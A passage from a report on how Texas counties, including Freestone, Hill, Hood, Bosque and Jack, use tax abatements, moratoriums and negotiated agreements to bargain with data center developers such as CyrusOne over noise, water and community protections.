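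The Phase 1 agreement also remains in force, and Ridge said in June that CyrusOne had kept to its terms. If that agreement limits noise at the edge of the Phase 1 site, CyrusOne has some reason to use similar equipment across the road. But if neighbors complain about noise in a few years, the company could argue that the noise comes from Phase 2.

Other Texas officials see abatements as Lane does. Butch Carmack, a Bastrop County commissioner, said they are "all the state gives us". Bell County postponed a plan to exclude data centers from abatements because officials feared losing their leverage, according to Texas Scorecard's *Bell County Postpones Removing Data Centers From Tax Abatements*. Counties lose this leverage when a developer decides it can do without the money. In October 2026, Stream Data Centers withdrew from talks with Young County over an abatement that would have included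 environmental protections for residents. The city of Graham then tried to recover some of those protections through a water and wastewater agreement, as the Olney Enterprise's *Graham Seeks Data Center Safeguards After County Abatement Talks Collapse* (2026) reports. Freestone officials would find that hard to copy because CyrusOne plans to use a well and trucked-in water.

Some counties have tried to go further:

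- Hill County approved a pause on data center construction in May 2026, although its attorney warned that developers might sue, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports.
- Hood County's commissioners voted down moratoriums in February but added data centers to their rules for development permits, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan*. In June they nevertheless approved a large project without conditions, amid concerns about the law, as reported by Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*.

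Freestone County could try either approach for the three other data centers Lane mentioned. It also has routine powers, such as regulating floodplains and the use of county roads, which could reduce construction damage but wouldn't stop a project. The pause Abram requested would have carried the same legal risk as Hill County's, and CyrusOne had already started work.

The state has more power, as Lane told residents. In July the developer Diode dropped plans for a data center in neighboring Henderson County after deciding that they didn't meet Governor Abbott's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). CyrusOne's campus is already under construction, whereas Diode's data center was only a proposal, so similar pressure at Freestone would be more likely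 to change how CyrusOne builds than to stop construction.

### Bosque and Jack counties

CyrusOne's campus at the Thad Hill plant is in Bosque County. *Bosque County Commissioners discuss data center tax abatement* (Belefanti, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the county's commissioners discussed renegotiating a tax abatement for a data center. It isn't clear whether the abatement was CyrusOne's or another developer's.

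In Jack County, CyrusOne responded to opposition by improving its offer. It wants to build beside a power plant owned by Vistra, another large generating company, and to run the campus on its own gas generators until it can connect to the grid in 2029 or later. John Hatem, then CyrusOne's president, answered questions at a community meeting on 28 May, according to the Jacksboro Herald-Gazette's *Locals look for answers at CyrusOne meeting*. In CyrusOne's survey before the meeting, 39% of respondents opposed the project, 26% supported it and 35% were unsure. The company didn't publish the same breakdown for its survey afterwards.

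CyrusOne then cut the tax break it was requesting from 30% to 15% and tripled its proposed support for emergency services to $1.5 million. The draft agreement also covers setbacks from homes, shielded lighting and road repairs, and calls for at least half of the construction workers to come from the county "when possible". If CyrusOne broke these terms, the county could recover all the forgone tax, with penalties and interest. The commissioners moved their hearing on the agreement to 27 July, according to the Jacksboro Herald-Gazette's *Hearing rescheduled to July*.
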